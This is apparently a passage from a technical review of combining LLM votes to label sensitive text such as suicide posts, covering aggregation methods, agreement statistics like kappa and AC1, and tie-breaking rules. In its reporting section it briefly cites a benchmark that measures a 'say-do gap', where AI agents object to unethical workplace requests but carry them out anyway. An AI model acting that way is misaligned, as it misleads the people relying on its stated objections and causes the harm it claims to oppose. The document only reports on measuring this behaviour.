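In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for hidden causes of the models' shared mistakes. Their method assumes that the models' scores reflect both an item's true quality and other features, such as length or style, that influence many models at once. One version, CARE-SVD, analyses how the scores vary together and takes the strongest shared pattern as the true quality. The other, CARE-Tensor, sorts the models into three groups that seem independent of one another and uses the joint patterns across the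 groups to separate quality from the other influences.

Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two of their 12 datasets bear directly on safety. In one, the models judged whether comments were toxic, and in the other, they chose the safer of two AI replies:

| Method | Toxic comments | Safer reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain majority | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.5% | 54.8% |
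| MACE (an older label-free method) | 73.2% | 73.5% |
| CARE-SVD | 77.8% | 69.0% |
| CARE-Tensor | 74.9% | 73.1% |

Dawid–Skene scored four points above the majority vote on one dataset and 15 below it on the other, where it did little better than guessing. CARE was more stable, but the version that did best on toxic comments fell slightly below the majority vote on safer replies. A team without gold labels would not have known which version to use. The two research groups' toxicity results also overlap, since both sets of comments come from the same public collection.

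CARE-SVD relies on quality being the strongest pattern the models share. On posts about suicide, the strongest pattern might instead be a tendency to flag any mention of the subject, and the method would then treat that tendency as the truth. Where the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right pattern.

### Choosing members by the information they add

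Another approach is to choose models whose votes overlap less. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one whose votes most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the true label, a reduction measured as mutual information. A model scores poorly if it is inaccurate or if the existing members' votes already provide the same information.

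They tested the method with 12 models on 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. It chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas choosing by accuracy alone gave a panel dominated by OpenAI models. The five-model panels chosen by the method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for panels of the five most accurate models. In one of the runs, GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9%, so adding four models helped little.

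The method also needs many gold labels. Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of the statements, about 6,700, to choose the models and learn the most likely label for each pattern of votes. Five models can produce 32 patterns, but 12 can produce 4,096, many of which rarely or never occur in the labelled data, so the full panel of 12 did worse than the panel of five.

Their theory puts a limit on what any combination rule can achieve. It assumes that a shared, normally distributed difficulty affects all the models, with correlation ρ between their underlying tendencies to err. This is not the same quantity as the error correlation used earlier. If every model has accuracy a and the two labels are equally common, the error rate of an unlimited panel approaches

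Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and the average correlation of 0.55 found on the medical statements, the limit is about 13%. Kohli's results are consistent with such a limit, since neither Dawid–Skene nor accuracy weighting closed more than 11% of the gap to an independent panel.

### What to do with few gold labels

The methods differ greatly in how much human labelling they require:

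| Method | Gold labels needed for fitting | Results on safety or health material |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | None | The baseline in the tests below |
| Log-odds weights | Enough at-risk and harmless items to estimate both rates for every model | Depends on the quality of the estimates |
| Dawid–Skene | None, or a few hundred to set the starting point | Better on toxic comments, much worse on safer replies |
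| Ising model | None, but 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items in the tests | About 10 points above majority on toxic comments |
| CARE | None, or a small set to identify the right pattern | 6 to 9 points above majority on toxic comments, −1 to +3 on safer replies |
| Mutual-information selection | About 6,700 in the medical test | Error 0.7 points lower than with the most accurate models |

None of these results concerns posts about suicide or abuse. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) does use weights on posts about suicide. One of its two methods for handling uncertain cases combines BERT, an older and smaller language model, with other classifiers and caps BERT's share of the vote, because BERT recognises explicit statements well but implicit ones poorly. A single weight based on average accuracy would not reflect this difference and could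 let BERT outvote the others on implicit statements, where it is weakest.

A few gold labels can be more useful than a sophisticated formula. On three of four benchmarks, Berti-Equille could use 20 labelled questions to pick a single system that was more accurate than every voting method tested. This worked because the systems differed so much in quality. Twenty labels could not separate Claude from GPT-5 on the crisis posts, where the two scored almost the same. At a prevalence of 5%, 20 randomly chosen posts would also include only about one at-risk post, far too few to compare how often the models miss such posts.

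Without suitable gold labels, a plain majority is the sensible default for models of similar quality, because weighting them would gain little and the team could not tell if it went wrong. The team can still prevent one base model from dominating the vote. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting harmful German tweets. Its nine voters form three equal groups, and the voters in each group share a model and training method.

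A team with enough gold labels can set the weights on some of them and use the rest to compare the plain majority, the best single model and a log-odds vote. The comparison should count misses and false alarms separately, because when prevalence is low, weights may improve overall accuracy mainly by flagging fewer people at risk.

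## Which statistic should report agreement between models?

Without gold labels, a team cannot tell how accurate its models are or whether their errors are correlated. It can still count how often the models give the same label, and many studies report that figure as a sign of quality. But different measures of agreement can give very different values for the same votes. In the example below, raw agreement is 0.96 and Cohen's kappa is 0.31.

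### Five statistics and their ideas of chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs of models that give the same label, averaged over all posts. If r models label a post and rⱼ of them choose label j, the post scores

Σ rⱼ × (rⱼ − 1) ÷ [r × (r − 1)], summed over the labels

With two models, a post scores 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. When three models split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the post scores one-third. Some studies instead report the share of posts on which all the models agree, which counts a two-to-one split as zero.

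Two models that rarely flag anything will agree on most posts even if their flags have nothing to do with each other. Chance-corrected statistics try to remove this effect. Many of them, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, share one form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement statistic is 1 when the models agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Chance agreement can't be observed, so it has to be calculated from an assumption about how the models would label posts if they were guessing, and that assumption differs between statistics.

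*Cohen's kappa* compares two models. It assumes that each model hands out labels at random, at the rates it actually used them. If model A gives label j to a share aⱼ of the posts and model B gives it to a share bⱼ, then

chance agreement = Σ aⱼ × bⱼ

*Fleiss' kappa* covers any number of models. It assumes that all of them draw their labels from one shared pool, in which label j makes up a share πⱼ of all the votes:

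chance agreement = Σ πⱼ²

*Krippendorff's alpha* uses the same kind of pool but counts disagreements:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa when the labels are unordered and no votes are missing, unless the sample is tiny. If the labels are ordered, researchers can weight a disagreement between "none" and "high" more heavily than one between "none" and "low".

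*AC1*, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, rests on a different idea. It assumes that raters guess on only some posts and that a guess is equally likely to be any label. With two labels, a guess therefore produces agreement half the time. Gwet estimates the share of posts that involve guessing as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average flag rate. This share is 1 when the models flag half the posts and approaches 0 as flags become rare. Half of it is 2π(1 − π), and for Q labels the formula becomes

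chance agreement = Σ πⱼ × (1 − πⱼ) ÷ (Q − 1)

As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this term cannot exceed 0.5, whereas the chance term in kappa can come close to 1.

The statistics also differ in the data they can handle:

| Statistic | More than two models | Missing votes | Ordered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Yes, averaged over pairs | Yes, using the votes present | Counts exact matches only |
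| Cohen's kappa | One pair at a time | Leaves out posts that either model did not label | In a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Yes | Standard form needs equal numbers of votes | Not in the standard form |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Yes | Yes | In a weighted version, AC2 |

Missing votes need careful handling when the text is sensitive. In CRADLE, Google's filter blocked Gemini from labelling some posts, nearly all of which described a crisis. A statistic that leaves out posts with missing votes would have excluded these posts, even though they matter most.

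### A rare label in 1,000 posts

Suppose that two models each label the same 1,000 posts:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A flags | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A does not flag | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

They give the same label to 960 posts, so raw agreement is 0.96. Both models flag 3% of posts, so the chance term for kappa is 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.9418, and

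kappa = (0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418) = 0.31

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also 0.31. For AC1, the chance term is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0582, and

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.0582) ÷ (1 − 0.0582) = 0.96

*Agreement on flags* is a simpler figure that leaves out the 950 posts neither model flagged. It is the proportion of one model's flagged posts that the other also flagged, here 2 × 10 ÷ (30 + 30) = 0.33. Some researchers prefer the Jaccard index, which divides the number of posts both models flagged by the number at least one flagged, giving 10 ÷ 50 = 0.20. Researchers can use either figure if they name it in the report.

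The gap between kappa and AC1 comes mostly from their estimates of chance agreement, which are 0.9418 for kappa and 0.0582 for AC1. With two labels, the chance terms of Fleiss' kappa and AC1 always add up to 1. As flags become rarer, kappa's term approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0.

Kappa is also agreement on flags, corrected for chance. If the two models each flagged 3% of posts independently, each would flag 3% of the posts the other flagged. Correcting the observed agreement of 0.33 for this chance agreement gives (0.333 − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 0.03) = 0.31, which equals kappa. The same relation holds for any two models choosing between two labels. When flags are rare, kappa is therefore close to agreement on flags, and AC1 is close to raw agreement.

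A reader concerned with safety needs to see agreement on flags first, because two-thirds of the posts each model flags are not flagged by the other. A panel of these two models would flag 50 posts under an any-flag rule and 10 under unanimity. An agreement figure of 0.96 does not show this fivefold difference.

### The dispute over AC1

The argument for AC1 begins with the fact that kappa depends on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is 0.18 if the matching ratings are 52 "yes" and one "no", but 0.77 if they are 27 "yes" and 26 "no". *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used two annotators to check a system that finds AI harms in social media comments. Kappa was zero on some samples because one annotator had used only the common label.

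Kappa can also be too low when most posts are easy. Most posts in live traffic are plainly harmless, and two competent models will agree on them for good reason, yet kappa counts nearly all of this agreement as chance. According to *Multi-Label Agreement*, Konstantinidis and colleagues found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and they recommend AC1 for small samples with rare labels.

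The objection is that AC1 takes the rarity of flags as evidence that the models hardly ever guess. Two models could flag 3% of posts by lottery and still score very well, as these invented cases show:

| Pair of models | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Raw | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The example above | 10 | 40 | 950 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
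| Flags by lottery | 1 | 58 | 941 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| No shared flags | 0 | 60 | 940 | 0.94 | −0.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Flags on half the posts | 480 | 40 | 480 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

AC1 is nearly the same for the example, the lottery, and even two models that never flag the same post. Vach and Gerke argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance instead of fixing kappa, an objection *Multi-Label Agreement* also reports. AC1 can be positive even when the raters' labels are unrelated.

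AC1 is reasonable for a team that wants to know how much of a collection would keep its label if another model did the work, but it is a poor guide to whether models flag the same people as at risk. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 for models that decide which papers belong in a research review, because relevant papers are rare and a few mistakes would push kappa towards zero. The study also counts the relevant papers each model wrongly excludes, and AC1 is much less misleading when reported with such a count.

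### Two clinicians and three rare labels

The same problem occurs with human labels for sensitive text. Byun and colleagues report kappa and AC1 for each of the 15 labels, using the 60 posts that two clinicians both labelled in CRADLE's third round. For past self-harm, kappa was −0.03 and AC1 was 0.93.

These two values would result if one clinician had chosen the label for three posts and the other had chosen it for one different post. For past passive suicidal thoughts, AC1 was 0.97, and the figures fit each clinician choosing the label for one post, again with no overlap. For past active suicidal thoughts, kappa was 0.00 and AC1 was 0.98, and the figures fit a single post that only one clinician marked. AC1 was close to perfect on these three labels, although the clinicians apparently never chose the same post.

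Kappa is not reliable here either. If the one post that the second clinician marked for past self-harm had been among the three that the first clinician marked, kappa would have risen from −0.03 to 0.49. With so few cases, it is better to report the counts themselves.

The choice of statistic even affects whether the clinicians seem to have improved. Across the three rounds, mean AC1 rose from 0.86 to 0.89 and then 0.96, while mean kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.67 and then 0.63. This is partly because the scheme grew from six labels to 15, so the average label became rarer. The overlap between the two sets of labels for each post hardly changed (0.76, 0.74 and 0.76). Byun and colleagues describe consistency as higher by the third round, which is true of AC1 and of kappa for the label "no crisis" (0.62, 0.46 and 0.73). That label is common enough for kappa to be informative, and it determines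 whether a post is flagged at all.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they asked models to judge content while playing people with strong political views. One small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged only 3% to 6% of 458 memes as hateful. Mean kappa between personas from the same part of the political spectrum was 0.41, while mean AC1 was 0.93. The personas disagreed on 30% of the memes, but this includes any meme on which even one of the 400 personas dissented. Llama-3.1-70B flagged well over half of the political hate speech it judged, and kappa and AC1 were both 0.58.

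The meme example also shows that a high AC1 implies little about safety. Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected fewer than 10% of the hateful memes under every persona. Its labels agreed so closely across personas largely because it consistently labelled these memes harmless.

### Six judges on advice and violence

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest comparison of raw and chance-corrected agreement on AI safety. The researchers, from Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's IMDA, a government agency for digital media, built two sets of requests. The first had 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields, such as whether someone deserves a loan. They made these by having GPT-4o-Mini change the names, places and currencies in 50 requests from an existing safety benchmark.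 The second had 56 requests about violence, extremism, self-harm and crime.

GPT-4o-Mini answered every request, and the researchers translated the requests and replies from English into five other languages with Google Translate. Six models then judged each reply separately: GPT-4o-Mini itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. Each answered six yes-or-no questions. These were the results for English:

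| Question about the reply | Advice: raw | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw | Violence: alpha |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Does it handle cultural details well? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

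Raw agreement on helpfulness was the same for the advice and violence sets, but alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for violence. The judges found nearly all the advice helpful, so they could agree without distinguishing one reply from another. Within the advice set, raw agreement was higher on helpfulness than on explanations, but alpha was much lower on helpfulness.

Alpha was slightly negative in all six languages for verdicts on whether advice was safe. This can happen when one judge consistently differs from the rest. If one judge of six called every reply unsafe and the other five called every reply safe, two-thirds of the pairs of judges would agree, but alpha would be −0.2. The real panel showed a milder version of this pattern. Across languages, Haiku matched the other judges on only 45% of its safety verdicts, while each of the others averaged 79% to 85%.

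Haiku labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not advise in regulated fields. This reading was defensible, because the instructions listed "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences" as unsafe content. In a majority vote, the other five models would usually have outvoted Haiku. Low agreement showed that the judges interpreted the question differently, but not which interpretation was right.

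The researchers also compared each judge's own verdicts across the six languages. When Command-A judged the safety of advice, its verdicts matched 98.7% of the time and alpha was 0.09. Those figures imply that only about 0.7% of its verdicts were "unsafe", or roughly 13 of 1,800, and that when it called a reply unsafe in one language, it did so in another only about one time in ten. This is good reason to distrust its "unsafe" verdicts. But with so few of them, alpha is weak evidence of how Command-A would treat a collection with more unsafe replies.

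GPT-4o-Mini judged replies it had written itself and gave them all the same safety verdict in every language, so its raw self-agreement was 100% and alpha was undefined. Always giving the same verdict produces perfect agreement but doesn't help distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones.

In another test, the judges assessed ten rewritten versions of each English advice reply that varied in tone, length or structure. On safety, GPT-4o-Mini again had the highest raw self-agreement, at 98.9%, but its alpha was 0.13. Haiku's raw self-agreement was only 84.8%, but its alpha of 0.65 was the highest of the six judges because it used both labels often and fairly consistently.

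In one example, GPT-4o-Mini predicted a loan applicant's credit score without any disclaimer. Gemini labelled the English reply safe and its Hindi translation unsafe, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi label. The study had no gold labels beyond a few such checks, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. The published figures for advice in French and Farsi are identical on all six questions, which is probably a copying error. The violence set is small, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues give no confidence intervals. However, the contrast between the two sets is much too large to depend on these limitations.

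### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values of zero or less are "poor", values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which had two models label AI-safety papers, still uses these words.

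On this scale, the examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes have "slight" or "substantial" agreement, depending on how common the condition is. The two models in the example have "fair" agreement by kappa. By AC1, both they and the two models that flag posts at random would have "almost perfect" agreement.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale's labels do not apply to AC1, because its values are not comparable with those of kappa. Even so, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, counts 0.80 or more as excellent for either statistic. For the six judges of English advice, the raw agreement and alpha imply an AC1 of about 0.65. If the scale were applied to both statistics, the same verdicts would be "poor" by alpha and "substantial" by AC1.

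Even for kappa alone, adjectives don't reflect how the labels will be used. A kappa of 0.70 may be good enough for comparing how common a topic is in two forums but far too low for deciding which messages a crisis team will see. A report should therefore give the kappa value and the counts without an adjective.

### Agreement on the wrong label

No agreement statistic can detect a mistake that every model makes. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) proves this for any measure that depends only on whether labels match. If a shared error flips both models' labels on an item, the labels still match, so the measure stays the same.

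Gun had four open models search company annual reports for numerical limits in loan agreements. Gun then changed one rule that all four shared, so that limits in attached loan contracts also counted. Each model flagged 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points more reports, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Other language models later read in full 220 reports that none of the four had flagged and found a qualifying limit in 16. All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared, such as the rule for which passages they received.

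Kappa and AC1 do respond to such a change, but only because their chance terms depend on the flag rate. In Gun's test, kappa rose for all six pairs of models and AC1 fell for all six. Suppose two models disagree on 5% of items both before and after a change that raises each model's flag rate from 20% to 23%. Kappa goes from 0.84 to 0.86, and AC1 goes from 0.93 to 0.92. A team comparing two versions of its instructions could therefore report better agreement using kappa or worse agreement using AC1, even though the models disagree just as often with both versions.

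### A minimum report

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents carry out unethical requests at work, is a good example of reporting. Three judge models from different companies (o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) sorted 607 responses into four categories. One category, the "say-do gap", is for agents that object to a request in words but carry it out anyway.

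Bonás and colleagues report that all three judges agreed on 553 responses (91.1%), only two agreed on 53, and all three differed on one. Fleiss' kappa was 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.83. They also give kappa for each pair of judges, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.83, and the number of responses each judge placed in the say-do gap: 53 for o4-mini, 50 for Opus and 42 for Gemini. They removed a duplicate response before calculating anything, and they state that agreement does not rule out correlated errors.

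One useful thing is missing. At least two judges chose the say-do gap for 49 responses, but the published totals don't reveal how often all three did. Those totals alone would allow any number from 21 to 42. A table of vote patterns would answer the question, and it belongs at the head of a short list that any panel study could report:

1. *The vote patterns.* For three models and two labels, a table with the number of posts for each of the eight patterns takes up little space. Readers can calculate every statistic in this section from it, and also what any other voting rule would have done. Large panels produce too many patterns, so a team can instead give the number of posts with each possible count of flags, along with a two-by-two table for each pair of models. Blocked and unreadable answers need their own column.

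2. *Each model's flag rate.* This shows at once whether one model, like Haiku on advice, is applying a different standard.

3. *Agreement on flags*, for each pair of models. Schemes with several categories need it for every category, because good agreement on common labels can hide poor agreement on a rare one. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the same advice for kappa.

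4. *One chance-corrected figure with an interval.* Cohen's kappa suits two models, and Krippendorff's alpha suits larger panels, missing votes and ordered risk levels. AC1 can go beside either but should not replace it when flags are rare.

5. *Each model's agreement with itself* when it labels the same posts again, including its agreement on flags.

A bootstrap is the simplest way to get the interval. A program draws a sample of the same size from the labelled posts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It does this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gwet shows in *Large-sample variance of Fleiss' generalized kappa* that a widely used formula for the variance of Fleiss' kappa is not valid for confidence intervals, so the bootstrap is also safer than some software defaults. If several posts are versions of one original, like the 300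 requests that came from 50 originals, the program should draw all versions of an original together.

For the two models and 1,000 posts above, the 95% interval is roughly 0.15 to 0.47 for kappa and 0.94 to 0.97 for AC1. Kappa's interval is wide because the information about flags comes from only 50 posts. AC1's interval is narrow because it reflects overall agreement across all 1,000 posts, so it doesn't show that the models agree on which posts to flag.

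How often a model repeats its own answers helps to explain its disagreement with other models. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) put 60 yes-or-no dilemmas to five models three times each. Raw agreement between the models was 79%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.66. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer in all three runs on 85% of the dilemmas, so some of its disagreement with the others was probably random. Llama-3-8B never changed an answer but said "yes" only 17% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% for the other four, so its disagreement was systematic.

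## What should happen to a tied vote?

A vote is tied when no label has more votes than every other. The researcher then needs a second rule, and for text about suicide or abuse the natural choice seems to be the cautious tie-break, which picks the more serious of the tied labels. This catches some people the panel would otherwise miss, but whether that is worth the extra false alarms depends on which posts are tied.

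### Where ties come from

The most obvious cause of ties is an even number of models. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023), an early study of models as annotators, used four models and chose at random among the tied labels. In other studies with even panels, the voting threshold settles ties without a stated rule. Hu and Qu required four of six models to flag an item, so a three-three split counted as safe. Jain and colleagues also used a majority rule, but theirs required eight of 14 models to accept a piece of feedback, so a seven-seven split had the opposite effect and counted as invalid.

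A missing answer can leave an odd panel with an even number of votes, as happened when Google's filter blocked Gemini on some of the CRADLE posts. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi used three judges and two labels per task, which should never produce a tie. But their agreement figures suggest that no two judges gave the same answer on about 6% of roughly 276,000 replies. The three pairwise agreement rates add up to 138.7%. Replies on which all three judges agreed, 22.4% of the total, count three times in that sum and two-to-one splits count once, so the splits make up 71.5% and about 6% remain. On those remaining replies, at least one judge must have given neither of the two allowed labels.

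Panels with an odd number of models can also tie when there are three or more labels. Kohli's nine models tied on 11 of 1,000 MNLI items, four times by splitting 3–3–3 and seven times by splitting 4–4–1. They tied on four SNLI items and never on AlphaNLI, which has two labels. The three models that labelled the crisis posts tied more often, because each model voted for a whole set of labels. All three sets differed on 4.3% of the test posts and 2.5% of the training posts.

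Ghosh and colleagues avoided most such ties by splitting the question in two. Their three models first voted on whether a reply was safe. If at least two voted that it was unsafe, it received every harm category that any of the models had named.

The human votes behind gold labels can also tie. Kohli found 28 items across the three datasets on which the 100 human labellers split equally between two answers. The published gold label for these items depended on the order in which a program happened to count the answers. Reversing all 28 labels changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

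### The rules researchers use

*Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* has the most explicit cautious rule. Chang Yang and colleagues collected Reddit posts from a suicide forum and had several models rate them as "indicator" (no wish to die), "ideation", "behavior" or "attempt". Each post received the level with the most votes, and ties went to the higher level "to err on the side of caution". They do not name the models or report how many they used or how often votes tied, and they did not test the rule against any other.

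This rule needs levels ordered by urgency, and these are only roughly in that order. "Attempt" means a past attempt, whatever the writer feels now, while "behavior" includes a statement that the writer will kill themselves soon. Yet a tie between the two goes to "attempt". The numbering can also cause errors. "Attempt" is numbered 3 and text unrelated to suicide is numbered 4, so a program that took the larger number would turn a tie between them into "irrelevant", and Chang Yang and colleagues removed irrelevant posts from the data.

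For the 26 CRADLE test posts on which all three models differed, Byun and colleagues used Claude's answer because Claude had done well on its own. The panel's answers on those posts were therefore the same as Claude's, so the ties contributed nothing to the panel's 14-post lead over Claude. This rule isn't cautious, because if all three models answered and Claude chose "no crisis", the post got that label even though the other two had both found a crisis and disagreed only about its type. Voting first on whether there is any crisis would prevent this. In the training data, Byun and colleagues discarded the posts on which all three differed.

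Han and Takahashi broke ties in favour of the largest judge, using the fixed order Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B. If only one judge returned an allowed label, that label became the panel's. For some kinds of reply, this was not rare. In a sample of 240 replies to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, 35 had only one usable vote, so about 15% of these "majority" labels came from a single model. The order matters because the judges' labels differed so much. For one group of fine-tuned models, the repair method improved safety by 12.1 points based on Qwen's labels alone and worsened it by 0.1 based on Llama's alone.

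In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, ties between BERT and a set of language-model agents go to BERT. If there are three agents, one for each of the study's prompting strategies, they must be unanimous to overrule BERT, because a single agent siding with it ties the vote. This rule suits explicit statements of suicidal intent, but not implicit ones, where BERT is weak and the agents are supposed to help.

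Kohli broke ties with a reproducible random choice. A program passed the item's number and the models' votes through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number, and used the result to pick the winner. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same labels, and the rule favours no label or model. But a few ties can decide a close comparison. On MNLI, the panel beat the best single model by two items, and there were 11 ties.

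*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) considers two other options: setting tied questions aside as having no consensus, or collecting more votes until one answer leads. It recommends setting them aside when each question has a single correct answer and the expected accuracy is above one half. It describes a random choice as only slightly worse than collecting more votes. Wang and colleagues' two-thirds requirement also sets ties aside, since a tied label cannot have more than half the votes.

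### Four models and 10,000 posts

With two labels and an even number of models k, the cautious tie-break flags a text when at least k/2 models flag it, while labelling ties harmless raises that threshold to k/2 + 1. Choosing a tie rule is therefore choosing a threshold, and its consequences can be worked out as for any other threshold.

Take the 10,000 posts again, with 500 from people at risk, and four models that each flag 80% of those and 10% of the rest. If the models err independently, the posts divide like this:

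| Flags received | At-risk posts | Harmless posts | Share truly at risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 6,233 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 13 | 2,770 | 0.5% |
| 2 (tie) | 77 | 462 | 14% |
| 3 | 205 | 34 | 86% |
| 4 | 205 | 1 | 99.5% |

The four models tie on about 5% of posts. Three ways of treating those ties give very different panels:

| Tied posts are labelled | At-risk posts caught | At-risk posts missed | False alarms | Precision |
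|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 410 | 90 | 35 | 92% |
| At random | 448 | 52 | 266 | 63% |
| At risk | 486 | 14 | 497 | 49% |

Flagging tied posts catches 77 more at-risk posts than labelling them harmless, but it adds 462 false alarms, or six for each extra at-risk post caught. Flagging is the better choice only if missing an at-risk post is more than six times as bad as a false alarm.

The middle row matches the result for a majority of three such models because leaving out one of the four at random has the same effect as breaking ties with a coin toss. A 4–0 or 3–1 vote keeps its winner, and a 2–2 vote becomes 2–1 in either direction with equal probability. A fourth model with random tie-breaking therefore adds nothing, on average, to a panel of three. This argument does not assume independence, so it holds for real models too. Letting one named model break ties is no better than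 tossing a coin if all four are equally good and err independently, but it helps if that model is the best of the four.

Using a fifth model to break ties does better, and it has to read only the 538 tied posts because its vote cannot change any other label. It would flag 61 of the 77 at-risk posts and 46 of the 462 harmless ones. The final labels are the same as those from a majority vote of all five models, for about 5% of the cost of running the fifth model on every post.

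### The probability of risk at a tie

For k models with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, a tie consists of k/2 flags and k/2 votes for "harmless". The number of ways to arrange those votes is the same for both kinds of post and cancels out, so by Bayes' rule

odds of risk at a tie = π ÷ (1 − π) × [s(1 − s) ÷ f(1 − f)]^(k/2)

where π is the prevalence. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the bracket is 0.16 ÷ 0.09 = 1.78. Squaring that gives 3.16, and the odds are 0.166, which is a probability of 14%.

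Let P be this probability, and suppose a miss is as bad as c false alarms. Labelling a tied post harmless costs P × c on average, and flagging it costs 1 − P. Flagging is better if

c > (1 − P) ÷ P

which is 6.0 here.

If the models make errors equally often on both kinds of post, then s = 1 − f, the bracket is 1 and a tie leaves the odds unchanged. The probability that the tied post is at risk is then just the prevalence. If that is 5%, flagging the post is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A tie raises the probability of risk only when the models are less reliable on at-risk posts than on harmless ones, and lowers it when they are less reliable on harmless posts.

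The same 2–2 vote can therefore mean quite different things:

| Sensitivity and false-alarm rate of each model | Prevalence | Probability of risk at a 2–2 tie | Flagging pays if a miss is worse than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 and 0.10 | 5% | 14% | 6 false alarms |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 5% | 5% | 19 false alarms |
| 0.95 and 0.30 | 5% | 0.3% | 371 false alarms |
| 0.40 and 0.02 | 5% | 89% | 0.13 false alarms |
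| 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.05% | 0.16% | 632 false alarms |
| 0.80 and 0.10, error correlation 0.39 | 5% | 9% | 10 false alarms |

A cautious tie-break is a poor match for models that flag readily, as in the third row, because they already give almost every at-risk post three or four flags, so the ties are mostly harmless posts. The models in the fourth row rarely flag anything, so two flags out of four are strong evidence of risk, and labelling those ties harmless would be a serious mistake. A team that bases its tie rule on how dangerous the subject is, without looking at how its models err, can easily choose the wrong rule.

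The last row uses the beta-binomial model from the earlier examples. Correlated errors leave fewer at-risk posts among the ties (53) and more harmless ones (536). They also make a fifth vote less useful, because posts that split four models evenly tend to be hard for a fifth. The fifth model would flag 31 of the 53 at-risk posts and 208 of the 536 harmless ones.

A tie caused by a blocked answer deserves separate treatment. Google's filter blocked 14 posts, 13 of which described a crisis. It blocked about 3% of crisis posts and 0.5% of the others. If that ratio held elsewhere, a block would raise the odds of risk about sixfold before the other votes are counted. This estimate is very rough because the filter blocked only one harmless post, but it is a good reason not to treat a blocked answer as if the model had never been asked.

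### Which votes can change the label

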